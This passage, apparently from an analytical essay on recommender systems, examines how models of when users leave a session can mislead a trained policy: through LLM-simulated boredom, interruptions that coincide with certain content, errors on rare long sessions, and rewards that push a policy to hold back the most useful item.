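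None of these studies compares simulated and real exits after long runs of similar items. Until someone makes that comparison, a language model's report of boredom is weak evidence that a real person would have left.

### Exits that the recommendations did not cause

People also stop watching for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as a bus arriving or a friend calling. ContextSim covers some of these causes by giving each simulated user a daily schedule, with a location, mood, energy level and available time. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unexpected changes of plan and social commitments.

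Interruptions do little harm to an exit model if they are equally likely after any recommendation, because they only raise the overall risk of leaving. The model makes errors when interruptions coincide with particular content. Suppose commuters watch comedy on ten-minute rides and stop when they get off. Many exits in the log then follow comedy, and a policy trained with a model that has no information about the ride would learn to avoid comedy, even though it didn't cause those exits.

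### Sessions that the log does not contain

When exit risk is low, a small error in predicting it can greatly change the estimated value of a plan. If the true risk is 5 percent per video, a user watches 20 videos on average, but a predicted risk of 2 percent implies an average of 50. A policy will exploit such errors, just as it exploits exaggerated scores.

An exit model is likely to make errors on long runs of similar videos, which are rare in logs. It can have a high AUC on logged sessions and still mispredict exits in the sessions that a new policy creates. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in AlignUSER, which may extrapolate poorly to situations that people rarely reach. A platform could check for such errors by trying the new policy on a small group of users and comparing predicted with actual exits. It could then refit the exit model before training the policy further.

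### When a longer session serves the user worse

An accurate exit model can still lead to bad recommendations if the policy treats every exit as a loss. The Alibaba method assumes that a shopper who leaves liked nothing in the last set of items. But some shoppers leave because they have just found what they wanted, and the model would then learn that the most useful item makes people leave.

Suppose showing the right product earns a reward of 3 and the shopper then leaves satisfied. Each less useful item earns 0.70 but carries a 10 percent risk that the shopper gives up. Showing one of these first adds 0.70 and reduces the expected reward from the right product by 0.30, which is 10 percent of 3. The same calculation applies at every step, so a policy that maximizes total reward would hold the right product back until the end of the session.
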